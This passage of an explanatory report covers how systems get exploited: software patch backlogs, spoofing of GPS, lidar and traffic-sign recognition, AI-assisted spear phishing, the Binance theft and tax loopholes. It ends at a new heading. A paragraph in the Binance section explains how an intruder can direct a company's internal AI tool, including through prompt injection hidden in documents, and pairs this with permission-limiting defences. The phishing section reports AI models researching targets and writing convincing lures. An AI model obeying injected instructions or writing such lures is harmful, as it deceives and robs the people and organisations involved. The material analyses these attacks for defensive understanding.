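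As each server failed, its traffic moved to others, which then failed too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding within two hours. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was several months old. Slower patching would probably not have prevented this outage, although tests on newer machines might have.

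Still, the number of patches has grown so much that more failures would be unsurprising. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that each fix has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage at a particular company. The chance of at least one outage would then rise from about 16% to about 75%. The real odds are different because no company runs every Microsoft product and Microsoft combines many fixes in one update. But outages can become more common even if people test each patch as carefully as before.

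Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security says in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without the full set of tests. Those systems support almost everything else a company runs. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws that Mythos exposed, but even with the extra people, it still needs to find out what each change might break.

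Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance accepts the disruption as a necessary part of repair. He told Forlini that engineers have to close a cracked bridge to fix it, and that closing it is better than letting it collapse. He also expects the rate of discoveries and patches to peak and then fall. The backlog model gives the same result if maintainers can fix vulnerabilities faster than programmers add them.

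Defenders can also use AI to fix vulnerabilities faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool that finds vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, companies used its model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to companies fixing their own code, which meant they did not have to wait for volunteers. The figure comes from Anthropic itself, and it does not show how many patches broke something or how carefully anyone checked them.

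AI can help with testing by writing new tests and comparing how a program behaves before and after a change. Jeff Collins, head of the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds vulnerabilities faster than people at companies test and install patches, and AI testing would help reduce that delay. But an automated test can miss the same problem as a manual one if it runs on the wrong machines, as Microsoft's did.

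Owners can also protect themselves while they wait for a patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough activity logs. Some of these measures make vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them, and logs help defenders notice intruders who got in before the patch.

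## Deceiving sensors in aircraft, ships and cars

Patching a machine's software does not always protect it from false information about its surroundings. A sensor responds to a physical signal, such as a radio wave or a pulse of light, and the machine uses the reading to estimate the state of its surroundings. Anyone who can produce a similar signal can make that estimate wrong. Paul Layzell's measuring equipment had this weakness and gave good scores to evolved circuits that only relayed signals from nearby computers.

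Engineers call this kind of attack spoofing. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that spoofing is hard to recognise because the attacker doesn't touch the sensor or interfere with the digital data it sends. The machine can produce a wrong result even when every component works as designed.

### Imitating satellite signals

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes a measured distance by about 300 metres, which is how far radio waves travel in that time. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and civilian signals also typically lack encryption and any proof of who sent them (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*). A transmitter much closer than the satellites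 can drown out the real signals with a stronger imitation, and the receiver then calculates a false position. Jamming is simpler, because it only blocks the real signals and leaves the receiver with no position.

Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin took control of a GPS-guided drone in a public test in 2012. UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) describes their next test, on a yacht sailing about 30 miles off Italy. The team was aboard by invitation and used a device that cost about $2,000 to build, according to MIT Technology Review's *"Spoofers" Use Fake GPS Signals to Knock a Yacht Off Course* (2013). The false signal made the yacht appear to have drifted, and the autopilot's correction took it hundreds of yards off course. No alarm sounded, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*. Humphreys wrote in *PYA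 Supplement* (2013) that even the latest commercial receivers could not distinguish the false signals from real ones.

### Counts of affected flights and ships

Interference with satellite navigation is now routine near conflicts. IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects data that aircraft record automatically when they lose the GPS signal. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. This rate mainly measures jamming, and IATA is still developing a separate measure of spoofing.

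Counts of spoofing depend more on pilots' reports, which are very incomplete. According to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during the approach to landing. The article also gives an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000. Slides (2026) from a workshop held by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, show that pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of interference, which implies a smaller undercount of 12 to 38 events per report. Reports may also fall because EASA guidance (2026) lets airlines leave out jamming that had no effect on safety.

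Ships broadcast their GPS positions to one another by radio, and Raymaker and colleagues searched these broadcasts for movements that no ship could make. Their data covered more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. A position counted as anomalous if it was over land, implied a speed above 60 knots or lay more than 5 km from the ship's predicted path. They flagged a ship only if at least 70% of its positions in a half-hour were anomalous. They then looked for places where several ships showed the same problem at the same time, which a single faulty transmitter or dishonest captain could not explain.

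They flagged 2,663 vessels, or about 0.7%, and found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing. The typical episode lasted 40 minutes. In one Red Sea hotspot, ships' reported positions jumped onto false straight lines in January 2025. The container ship *MSC Antonia* showed the same lines before it ran aground there in May and was stuck for more than five weeks.

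The count is a lower bound. It leaves out some of the most dangerous attacks because the method ignores displacements of less than 5 km, and it would have missed Humphreys's yacht test. An error of a few hundred metres can put a ship on a reef without looking strange on the screen, whereas a crew would be alarmed to see their ship appear at an airport.

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 caused far more interference. *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*, published by Inside GNSS, reports that the maritime data company Windward counted more than 1,100 affected vessels in the Gulf within 24 hours. Many of these ships were probably bystanders. An analyst told Lloyd's List that Iran seemed to be trying to stop ships from using the Strait of Hormuz, while neighbouring countries had turned on their defences against drones. The count therefore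 shows how easily a transmitter can disrupt navigation over a region, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could bring a particular ship to a chosen place.

### Cross-checks and signed signals

Pilots and ships' officers can compare GPS with instruments that don't use satellites. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight to Kuopio that broke off its approach because of jamming. The crew changed runway and direction of approach and still landed on time. EASA tells crews to watch for signs of spoofing such as shifts in the aircraft's clock, false terrain warnings, or an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed. It also asks air traffic services to keep ground radio beacons working so that crews can navigate without satellites.

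A cross-check helps only if the second instrument is independent of the first. Some aircraft combine satellite positions with readings from motion sensors, and EASA warns that spoofing may shift the combined position too. Turning GPS off also causes problems. Humphreys points out that a ship's gyrocompass needs a latitude estimate to correct its errors, and that this estimate normally comes from GPS. During the Hormuz crisis, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) noted that an experienced crew might get through by sight. But the crew's electronic chart would still show other ships in the wrong places, because those ships were broadcasting false positions.

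Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has added a digital signature to its free civilian signal that lets a receiver check that the navigation data came from Galileo and hasn't been changed. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) traces the first designs to 2013, but the service only became operational in July 2025. The signature doesn't stop anyone from transmitting false signals, and it doesn't protect against jamming.

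The signature covers the data in the signal, such as the satellite's orbit, but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to measure distance. An attacker could in principle shift the receiver's calculated position by rebroadcasting a genuine signal late, without changing the signed data. Galileo's operators are developing a second service to authenticate the part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* says that testing on satellites began in December 2025, and the service had not yet launched in July 2026.

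Few vehicles can use even the first service. Since December 2025, new trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph (a device that records driving times) that checks the signatures. Some professional timing receivers also check them, and one company has built the check into a chip for watches and tracking tags. There are plans for Galileo to carry signatures for GPS data too. A US advisory board has recommended a similar service for GPS. RNT Foundation's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025) says this service would work for receivers that can connect to the internet. A ship or aircraft without a connection would need another defence.

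### False objects in front of a lidar

Many self-driving cars use lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses in many directions and times the reflections to build a three-dimensional map of points. An attacker can add false points to this map by firing laser pulses that the sensor registers as reflections. In the 2019 study of lidar attacks, the car's object detector usually didn't classify the false points as an obstacle, so researchers used an optimisation method to choose points that it would. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives their success rate as 75%. The false obstacle appeared two to eight metres ahead of a car running Baidu's Apollo driving software, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021).

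This and several later studies tested one older lidar model, the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* reports tests of nine lidars and three types of object detector. Takami Sato, one of the researchers, says in Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* that the method for injecting a chosen false object worked only on first-generation lidars. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and give each pulse a recognisable pattern, so an attacker can't easily predict what a real reflection should look like.

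The newer lidars were still vulnerable to a less precise attack, in which the same team hid five real cars by overwhelming the sensor with false pulses instead of imitating an object. The exact timing of the pulses matters much less in this attack because the attacker only has to spoil the real measurements. In 2026, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* still cited earlier research in which none of the existing defences prevented serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian.

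Even a successful attack on a lidar may not harm the car. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how each false reading would pass through the rest of the vehicle. Camera data may contradict the lidar, or the false object may last for too few frames to affect steering or braking. They judge it difficult to place a false object within five metres of a car that has modern sensors and a robust detector. They consider it more practical to create a false vehicle farther away that appears to move towards the car. The software that predicts traffic could then trigger hard braking before the two seemed to meet.

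Attackers may not need a laser to deceive a lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes experiments in which flat mirrors redirected a lidar's own pulses, creating phantom obstacles or concealing real ones. These effects disrupted Autoware, a driving program. Giving the pulses a distinctive pattern is unlikely to help much against this attack, since the pulses a mirror returns still have the right pattern.

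### Traffic signs and the cars on sale

Researchers have also designed stickers that stop image-recognition programs from detecting a traffic sign. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three methods of making such stickers on four recent commercial car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Since carmakers keep their software secret, the researchers designed the stickers to fool two publicly available programs and then tried them on the cars.

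Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, including one that could read both. The team tested each of these five pairs of car and sign with three methods and two versions of the stickers, making 30 combinations. They did three drives for each combination, at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Method | Success on unfamiliar programs in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a commercial car |
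|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, but both were against the same car's stop-sign reader. The method with the best published result never worked. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the failures, because the researchers' versions did about as well as the originals or better under the original conditions. But three runs are too few to prove that an attack never works, since one that succeeded a third of the time would still fail all three runs about 30% of the time.

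Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory of signs is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Stickers can hide a sign from such a car only if they work every time the car might otherwise detect it. If a car has *n* chances to detect a sign and the stickers work with independent probability *p* each time, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is *p*ⁿ. With ten chances, stickers that work 90% of the time succeed in only about 35% of drives. Laboratory studies usually averaged the results for separate images, so they would have reported 90%.

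Memory doesn't explain the whole pattern. The only car that the stickers fooled remembered stop signs, and the only car that didn't remember them resisted every attack. Differences between the public programs and the carmakers' software probably also matter. An attack can exploit a peculiarity of one recognition program that another doesn't share, much as Layzell's oscillators changed frequency when he replaced their transistors.

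Memory also makes it easier to trick a car into seeing a false sign. The sign has to fool the car only once, so if it has *n* chances and each works with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten chances, a sign that works just 10% of the time would succeed in about 65% of drives. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their low overall success rate is weak evidence about false signs. An earlier study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. The two results are compatible because an attack that works reliably on one car can fail on another.

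### Accelerometers disturbed by sound

An accelerometer measures changes in motion. The kind in phones and cars contains a tiny weight on springs, and an electrical circuit detects how far the weight moves. Sound at the right pitch makes the weight vibrate even when the device is still. The sensor takes readings at regular intervals, so if it takes each one at the same point in the vibration's cycle, the device registers constant acceleration.

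In 2017, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues used this effect in *WALNUT* to make accelerometers report values the researchers chose. They tested about 20 accelerometers from five makers. According to HackerNoon's *Hackers Use $5 Speakers to Control Smartphone and Fitbit Using Sound Waves*, the researchers notified the chip makers and proposed changes to hardware and software. For example, software can take readings at irregular intervals so that the vibration no longer looks like a steady push.

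Controlling a sensor inside a working product was harder than disturbing one on a bench. A year later, Tu, Lin and colleagues wrote in *Injected and Delivered* that few attacks had shown effective control over motion sensors in real systems. Earlier methods had ignored small drifts in the timing of the sensor's readings, which gradually spoil an attack that depends on precise timing. Disrupting a sensor takes less precision than controlling it, and researchers had already crashed a drone by using sound to disturb its gyroscope, which measures rotation.

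### Distance, detection and repair

Someone who attacks software can often reach any vulnerable copy connected to the internet. A transmitter near the ground has a limited range, because the Earth curves away beneath its signal. Raymaker and colleagues estimate the range in kilometres as:

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the transmitter and the ship's antenna in metres. If both are 10 metres up, the range is about 26 km. A transmitter 100 metres up can reach an antenna at 30 metres from about 64 km away. If each transmitter had a range of 50 km, an attacker would need roughly 46,000 of them to cover the world's oceans, although a few could cover the busiest straits. A transmitter on an aircraft reaches farther. A laser attack needs a clear line to the sensor and accurate aim, and a small aiming error from 100 metres away can make the beam miss a moving car by several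 metres.

An attack can still affect an aircraft after it has flown out of range. ICAO's workshop slides cover 397 transatlantic flights that met spoofing over the Black Sea. On about 10% of them, the receivers had not recovered by the time the aircraft had crossed Europe and reached the ocean. These aircraft were still broadcasting the lowest grade of position accuracy, which means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles.

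Attackers also tend to get fewer useful tries at physical attacks. An attacker can buy a lidar and practise on it in private, just as a hacker can test an exploit on a copy of a browser. But the purchased sensor doesn't reproduce the car's cameras, memory and movement, and a failed test on the road may attract attention. Large-scale interference is usually obvious. In May 2026, Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* described about 120 ships that appeared to be inland from Abu Dhabi, with reported speeds of nearly 50 knots even though they weren't moving. Crews who noticed the interference knew to distrust their screens, but that didn't restore their correct positions.

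Fixing these flaws can take much longer than the weeks organisations typically need to install a software patch. Twelve years passed between the first designs for Galileo's signature and its launch, and the EU's rule applies only to newly registered trucks and buses. If owners replaced a tenth of the fleet each year and did not retrofit the old vehicles, half would still lack the check after five years. Some defences need only new software. For example, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (*D-SLAMSpoof*, 2026) detected false lidar readings by comparing them with data from the motion sensors that many autonomous vehicles already carry. Airlines have to wait longer for better satellite receivers, because in February 2026 IATA still listed both the equipment and its performance standards as under development.

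## Deceiving people: phishing and impersonation

Social engineering means deceiving someone into doing what an attacker wants, such as revealing a password, running a program or sending money. Phishing is social engineering through email or other messages, often with a link to a fake login page. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to a particular person.

People can't be patched like software, but employers can train their staff, filter the messages that reach them, or organise work so that one deceived employee can't do much harm.

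### What a success rate counts

Suppose an attacker emails a link to 1,000 people. A hundred click it, 30 enter a password, and one sends money. The success rate is 10%, 3% or 0.1%, depending on what counts as success. Most experiments report clicks, because researchers can count them without stealing anything, but a click often does no damage by itself.

The rate also depends on whether it counts messages or people. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received about one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. A typical simulation fooled 10% of them, but over 56% clicked at least once. If everyone had an independent 10% chance of clicking each month, the expected share would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The emails varied too much in difficulty for this to be a proper test,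 but the result suggests that clicking was not confined to a few careless people. Avoiding one email was also a poor predictor of avoiding the next.

### Phishing emails written by AI

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and then randomly divided them into four groups.

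| Type of phishing email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for each person's work, interests and colleagues, and used what it found to write them an email. Its research was accurate and useful for 88% of people, and it profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases. Similar studies a year earlier found that AI needed human help to match the experts.

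With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the 54% is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The AI could have been noticeably better or worse than the experts, though both clearly beat the control. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, so the experiment did not compare the AI with experts who had researched each target. Only 60 of the 101 people showed any sign of activity after signing up, so some may never have seen their email.

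AI made the clearest difference in cost. The automated process cost about four cents per email, while researching and writing one by hand took about 34 minutes. If hand-tailored emails also fooled 54% of recipients, an attacker would need about an hour of work per click by hand, or seven cents with AI. Heiding's team used models from 2024, and newer ones are much better.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 180 working adults in the United States to examine which details make phishing emails convincing. Participants answered questions about their jobs, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote phishing emails for them at four levels of detail. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. Higher levels added the recipient's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised the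 odds that a person chose "open the link" by 28%.

Over three steps, the odds of clicking roughly double. If 20% of people would click at the lowest level, about 34% would at the highest. Participants knew that the emails were fake and only stated what they would do, so the survey can't predict clicks in a busy inbox. Their explanations are more informative. They found an email believable when its details fitted their routine, and suspicious when the details were wrong or vague or the request came through an unusual channel. An attacker who knows how a company works therefore has an advantage over one who guesses from public websites.

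### Trials of phishing training

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. To test this practice, Ho and colleagues randomly assigned hospital employees to five groups for the whole study. After a click, four groups saw different kinds of training page, while the control group saw an ordinary error message.

Training lowered the average failure rate by about 2 percentage points. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports that two of the researchers gave the figure as 1.7% at the Black Hat security conference. That is 17 fewer clicks for every 1,000 emails. The attacker's choice of email matters much more, since the least effective emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others fooled more than 30%. The hospital's separate annual security course made no detectable difference, even for people who had taken it recently.

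The effect was weak partly because few people received much training. In a typical month, 90% of staff did not click and so never saw the training page. More than half of the visits to it ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users completed the material. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

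An earlier trial found that training could make people more likely to fall for phishing repeatedly. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the participants at a large company saw a training page after clicking on a phishing email, and half did not. In the training group, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the other group. Interviews for *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) suggest why. Some employees became overconfident or concluded that mistakes had no consequences, and some thought the training page meant their IT department had stopped a real attack.

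*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of simulated emails and immediate feedback. But the study did not fully rule out other causes. Comparisons over time are especially hard to interpret because changing the emails can affect the click rate far more than the training did at the hospital. The study also found that during hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of the successful phishing cases, which made them at least three times as likely as their colleagues to fall for a phishing email. New staff don't yet know what a normal request looks like, so focusing help on them may be more useful than repeating the same lesson for everyone.

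### The share of breaches that involve people

People played a part in 62% of the security breaches covered by the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual review, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. The share was about 60% a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Like Verizon's patching figures, these predate the latest AI models.

Verizon also counts stolen passwords and ordinary mistakes as human involvement, so not all of those cases involved deception. DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 edition: misuse of login details in 32% of breaches, social engineering in 23%, errors in 14% and contact with malicious software in 7%. These add up to more than 60% because one breach can belong to several categories. For 2026, the training company NINJIO cites 16% for social engineering, but that figure uses a different classification,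 so it isn't evidence of a fall.

Attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches in Verizon (2026) and through stolen login details in 13%. This was the first time in 19 years of these reviews that vulnerabilities ranked first. But these shares can't show whether software or people are easier to exploit, because they leave out failed attempts. Attackers may have sent thousands of phishing emails for every one that led to a breach.

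### Imitated voices and faces

AI can now copy a person's voice or face, so hearing or seeing someone is a weaker check on a suspicious message than it used to be. According to Hong Kong police, an employee of the engineering company Arup suspected phishing in early 2024 when an email asked for a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's finance chief and other colleagues, all of them AI imitations, and sent the fraudsters about $25 million.

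More recent evidence is less precise. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an automatically generated summary of news reports, links AI to cryptocurrency thefts of more than $600 million by April. It mentions both imitated faces and voices and automated searches for vulnerabilities, so the total does not show how much was stolen through impersonation. Cases like Arup's can't provide a success rate, because few people report a suspicious call that they ended.

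### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. According to Binance's incident report, the attack took five months, and the thieves deceived employees, used stolen logins and exploited a flaw in the company's controls.

In June an engineer on the team that manages Binance's cryptocurrency wallets searched for a developer tool and downloaded a copy that attackers had tampered with. They had advertised this copy so that it appeared above the genuine version in search results, according to a source in The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's login details. That removed the attackers' access,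 but they had already learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets. Details of this kind made phishing emails more convincing in the survey by Francia and colleagues.

In September the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at an invented company contacted the engineer on a recruitment platform (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). After several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the interviewers asked him to download a coding test, which contained malware.

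On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later they used one developer's stolen login details and the other's computer to run a script against the service that approves transfers. Within four minutes they had moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets. They then took bitcoin and other currencies, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

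In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, the lawyer 이 (2026) recounts that Binance said nobody had stolen the secret keys that control its wallets. The attackers had instead exploited gaps in the approval system, so Binance's own service authorised the theft.

Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If those were the only failed attempts, the attackers succeeded about once in 58 tries, but that one success was possibly the largest theft in history by value. Binance's AI systems also blocked 22.9 million attempted scams and phishing messages in the 15 months to March, according to OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026). These totals are a poor measure of how well a company can resist a few patient attackers who study its engineers for months.

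### What was new in the attack

Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, thinks the Binance hack was new only in that the victim had AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he describes the other elements as familiar: tampered software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused login details and a developer account with too much power. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal has a commercial interest, since Cybore sells a system that monitors video calls for suspicious activity, but the published sequence of events supports him.

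Others suspect that the attackers used AI as well. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that AI was helping hackers and that the crypto industry suffered three or four hacks a day (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). 이 thinks the attackers probably used AI hacking tools against Binance but acknowledges that this is unconfirmed. After the theft, the attackers moved the money through about 12,000 wallets in some 40,000 transactions. Tom Robinson of the analysis company Elliptic attributes this to ordinary automation under human supervision (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). These views are compatible with Segal's, because AI can make an old method easier to carry out even where it is not essential.

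An internal AI tool is useful to an intruder because it already has permission to read files or act on other systems. Someone who takes over an employee's computer may be able to give the tool instructions as that employee. An outsider can also hide instructions in a document that the tool will read (prompt injection). One recommended defense is to limit what each tool can reach and where it can send data, and to separate permission to read from permission to make changes. With these limits, an attacker who deceives the tool gains little.

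Segal doubts that employees can learn to recognise a fake interview, because real coding interviews also ask candidates to download and run unfamiliar code. He advises employees to run such code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards, so that malware can't reach their work. He also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting the problem means admitting to a job search. He recommends that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

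### Controls that do not depend on human judgement

Filters remove phishing emails before anyone can respond to them. Heiding's team asked the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails. It caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to rule out an unacceptable error rate. A filter that wrongly blocked 15% of legitimate email would still flag none of the 18 about one time in twenty.

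Even with an excellent filter, phishing remains cheap. Suppose the filter stops 97.25% of AI-written emails and 54% of people click on the rest. An attacker who pays four cents per email then spends about $2.70 per click, compared with seven cents without the filter. The filter makes phishing 36 times as expensive but does not make it unprofitable, and in a large organisation even a small click rate means many people click.

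**Hardware security keys** protect people even when a fake login page fools them. A key is a small device that connects to a computer or phone. For each website, it creates a secret number that never leaves the device and a matching public number that the site keeps. At login, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the page's address, and the key signs both with its secret number. The site checks the signature against the public number. A signature made on a phishing page includes the wrong address, so the real site rejects it. A code sent by text message is weaker because a victim can type it into the fake page and the attacker can use it immediately.

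Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring these keys in early 2017. This is Google's own account, but the result compares well with the 2-point gain from training at the hospital. A key does not protect someone whose computer an attacker already controls, as happened to the Binance developers. Many organisations lack even weaker protection. Crowdfund Insider's *65% of Financial Services Breaches, Thefts Include Human Element* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that about 37% of organisations do not require a second proof of identity for administrators' accounts.

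**Second approvals** require two people to agree to a payment or a change. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of fooling each of them, the chance of fooling both is 1%. But suppose the approver simply trusts the colleague's judgement half the time. The attacker's chance then rises to 5.5%:

0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055

Requiring two people to approve a payment gives no protection if the attacker can act as both. At Binance the attackers controlled two wallet developers' computers, so a rule that needed approval from those two would not have stopped them. The second approver should therefore work on a separate device and check the payment against separate information.

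**Call-backs** protect against imitated voices and faces. An employee who receives an unusual request ends the conversation and calls the colleague back on a number from the company's own records. This reaches the real colleague, however good the imitation was. Replying to a suspicious email doesn't provide the same check, because the reply goes to the attacker. Call-backs fail if the attacker has changed the records or if the employee skips the call because the request seems urgent. Companies can prevent skipped calls by having the payment system block a transfer until another employee has recorded that the call was made.

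Payment delays give defenders time to notice a theft. Suppose staff take an hour on average to spot a fraudulent transfer and are equally likely to spot it in any given minute. If every large transfer has to wait *t* hours, the chance that nobody notices in time is e^(−t). That is 94% for a wait of four minutes, 37% for an hour and 2% for four hours.

A delay helps only if defenders can cancel the fraudulent transactions they discover. Binance received an internal alert about large transfers and suspended withdrawals, but this did not stop transfers that the attackers had already authorised. Staff had to devise new procedures to revoke those authorisations while the money was leaving. Binance and others later froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Recovering the rest is harder because some services that thieves use to exchange cryptocurrency say they cannot block transactions.

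An hourly limit on the total amount withdrawn protects a company even before anyone notices a theft. If Binance's internet-connected wallets had been limited to sending $100 million an hour, four hours of theft would have cost at most $400 million instead of $6.3 billion. Exchanges are reluctant to set such limits low because honest customers would have to wait for their money on busy days.

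## Loopholes in tax law and bank regulation

A loophole is a flaw in a set of rules that lets someone follow the wording and still get a result the rule-makers meant to prevent. A company that uses a tax loophole can act openly because it claims to be following the rules, whereas the thieves who robbed Binance had to take over employees' computers. Regulatory arbitrage means rearranging a business so that lighter rules apply, while the money and risks stay almost where they were.

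Tax avoidance is legal, but tax evasion, such as hiding income or claiming a false refund, is not. The boundary may stay unclear until a court rules. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) distinguishes "viable" schemes from "correct" ones. A viable scheme has a reasonable basis in some legal text, which can protect a taxpayer from penalties if they disclose the scheme. A correct scheme would also be upheld in court. Many schemes are viable but not correct, and the people who use them hope that nobody will check.

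### The Double Irish

A US company using the "Double Irish" set up two subsidiaries in Ireland, according to International Monetary Fund researchers quoted by the Tax Foundation. One sold products outside the United States. The other held the patents and similar property, and took most of the profit by charging the seller royalties.

The company that owned the patents was registered in Ireland but managed from a tax haven such as Bermuda. Irish law based such a company's tax residence on where it was managed, and US law based it on where it was registered. So Ireland treated the company as Bermudian, the United States treated it as Irish, and Bermuda did not tax its profits. Many groups also passed the royalties through a Dutch company to avoid tax on payments leaving Ireland, an addition known as the "Dutch Sandwich". Each country's rule could look reasonable by itself, and the flaw appeared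 only when a company combined the rules.

US companies had accumulated more than $1 trillion in profit offshore by the end of 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google to end use of 'double Irish'* (2020). This figure doesn't measure lost tax, and arrangements other than the double Irish contributed to it.

The structure was publicly known, and The Tax Adviser describes pressure on Ireland from the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ireland's finance minister announced the closure in October 2014, as Fortune's *Ireland closes notorious Double Irish tax loophole* (2014) reported. Companies could not set up new structures from 2015, but existing users had until the end of 2020 to reorganise. *The effect of closure of Double Irish* (2023) finds that existing users moved profit through it at an increasing rate between 2015 and 2019.

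Ireland also had reasons to keep these companies. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The End of the Double Irish* (2024) notes that the reforms came with tax incentives for multinationals that moved their intellectual property to Ireland. Christian Aid Ireland (2023) disputes that the reforms stopped companies from using Ireland as a route to tax havens. It cites interest payments on at least €70 billion of debt within corporate groups, which passed through tax-free Irish vehicles.

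### Cum-ex trades

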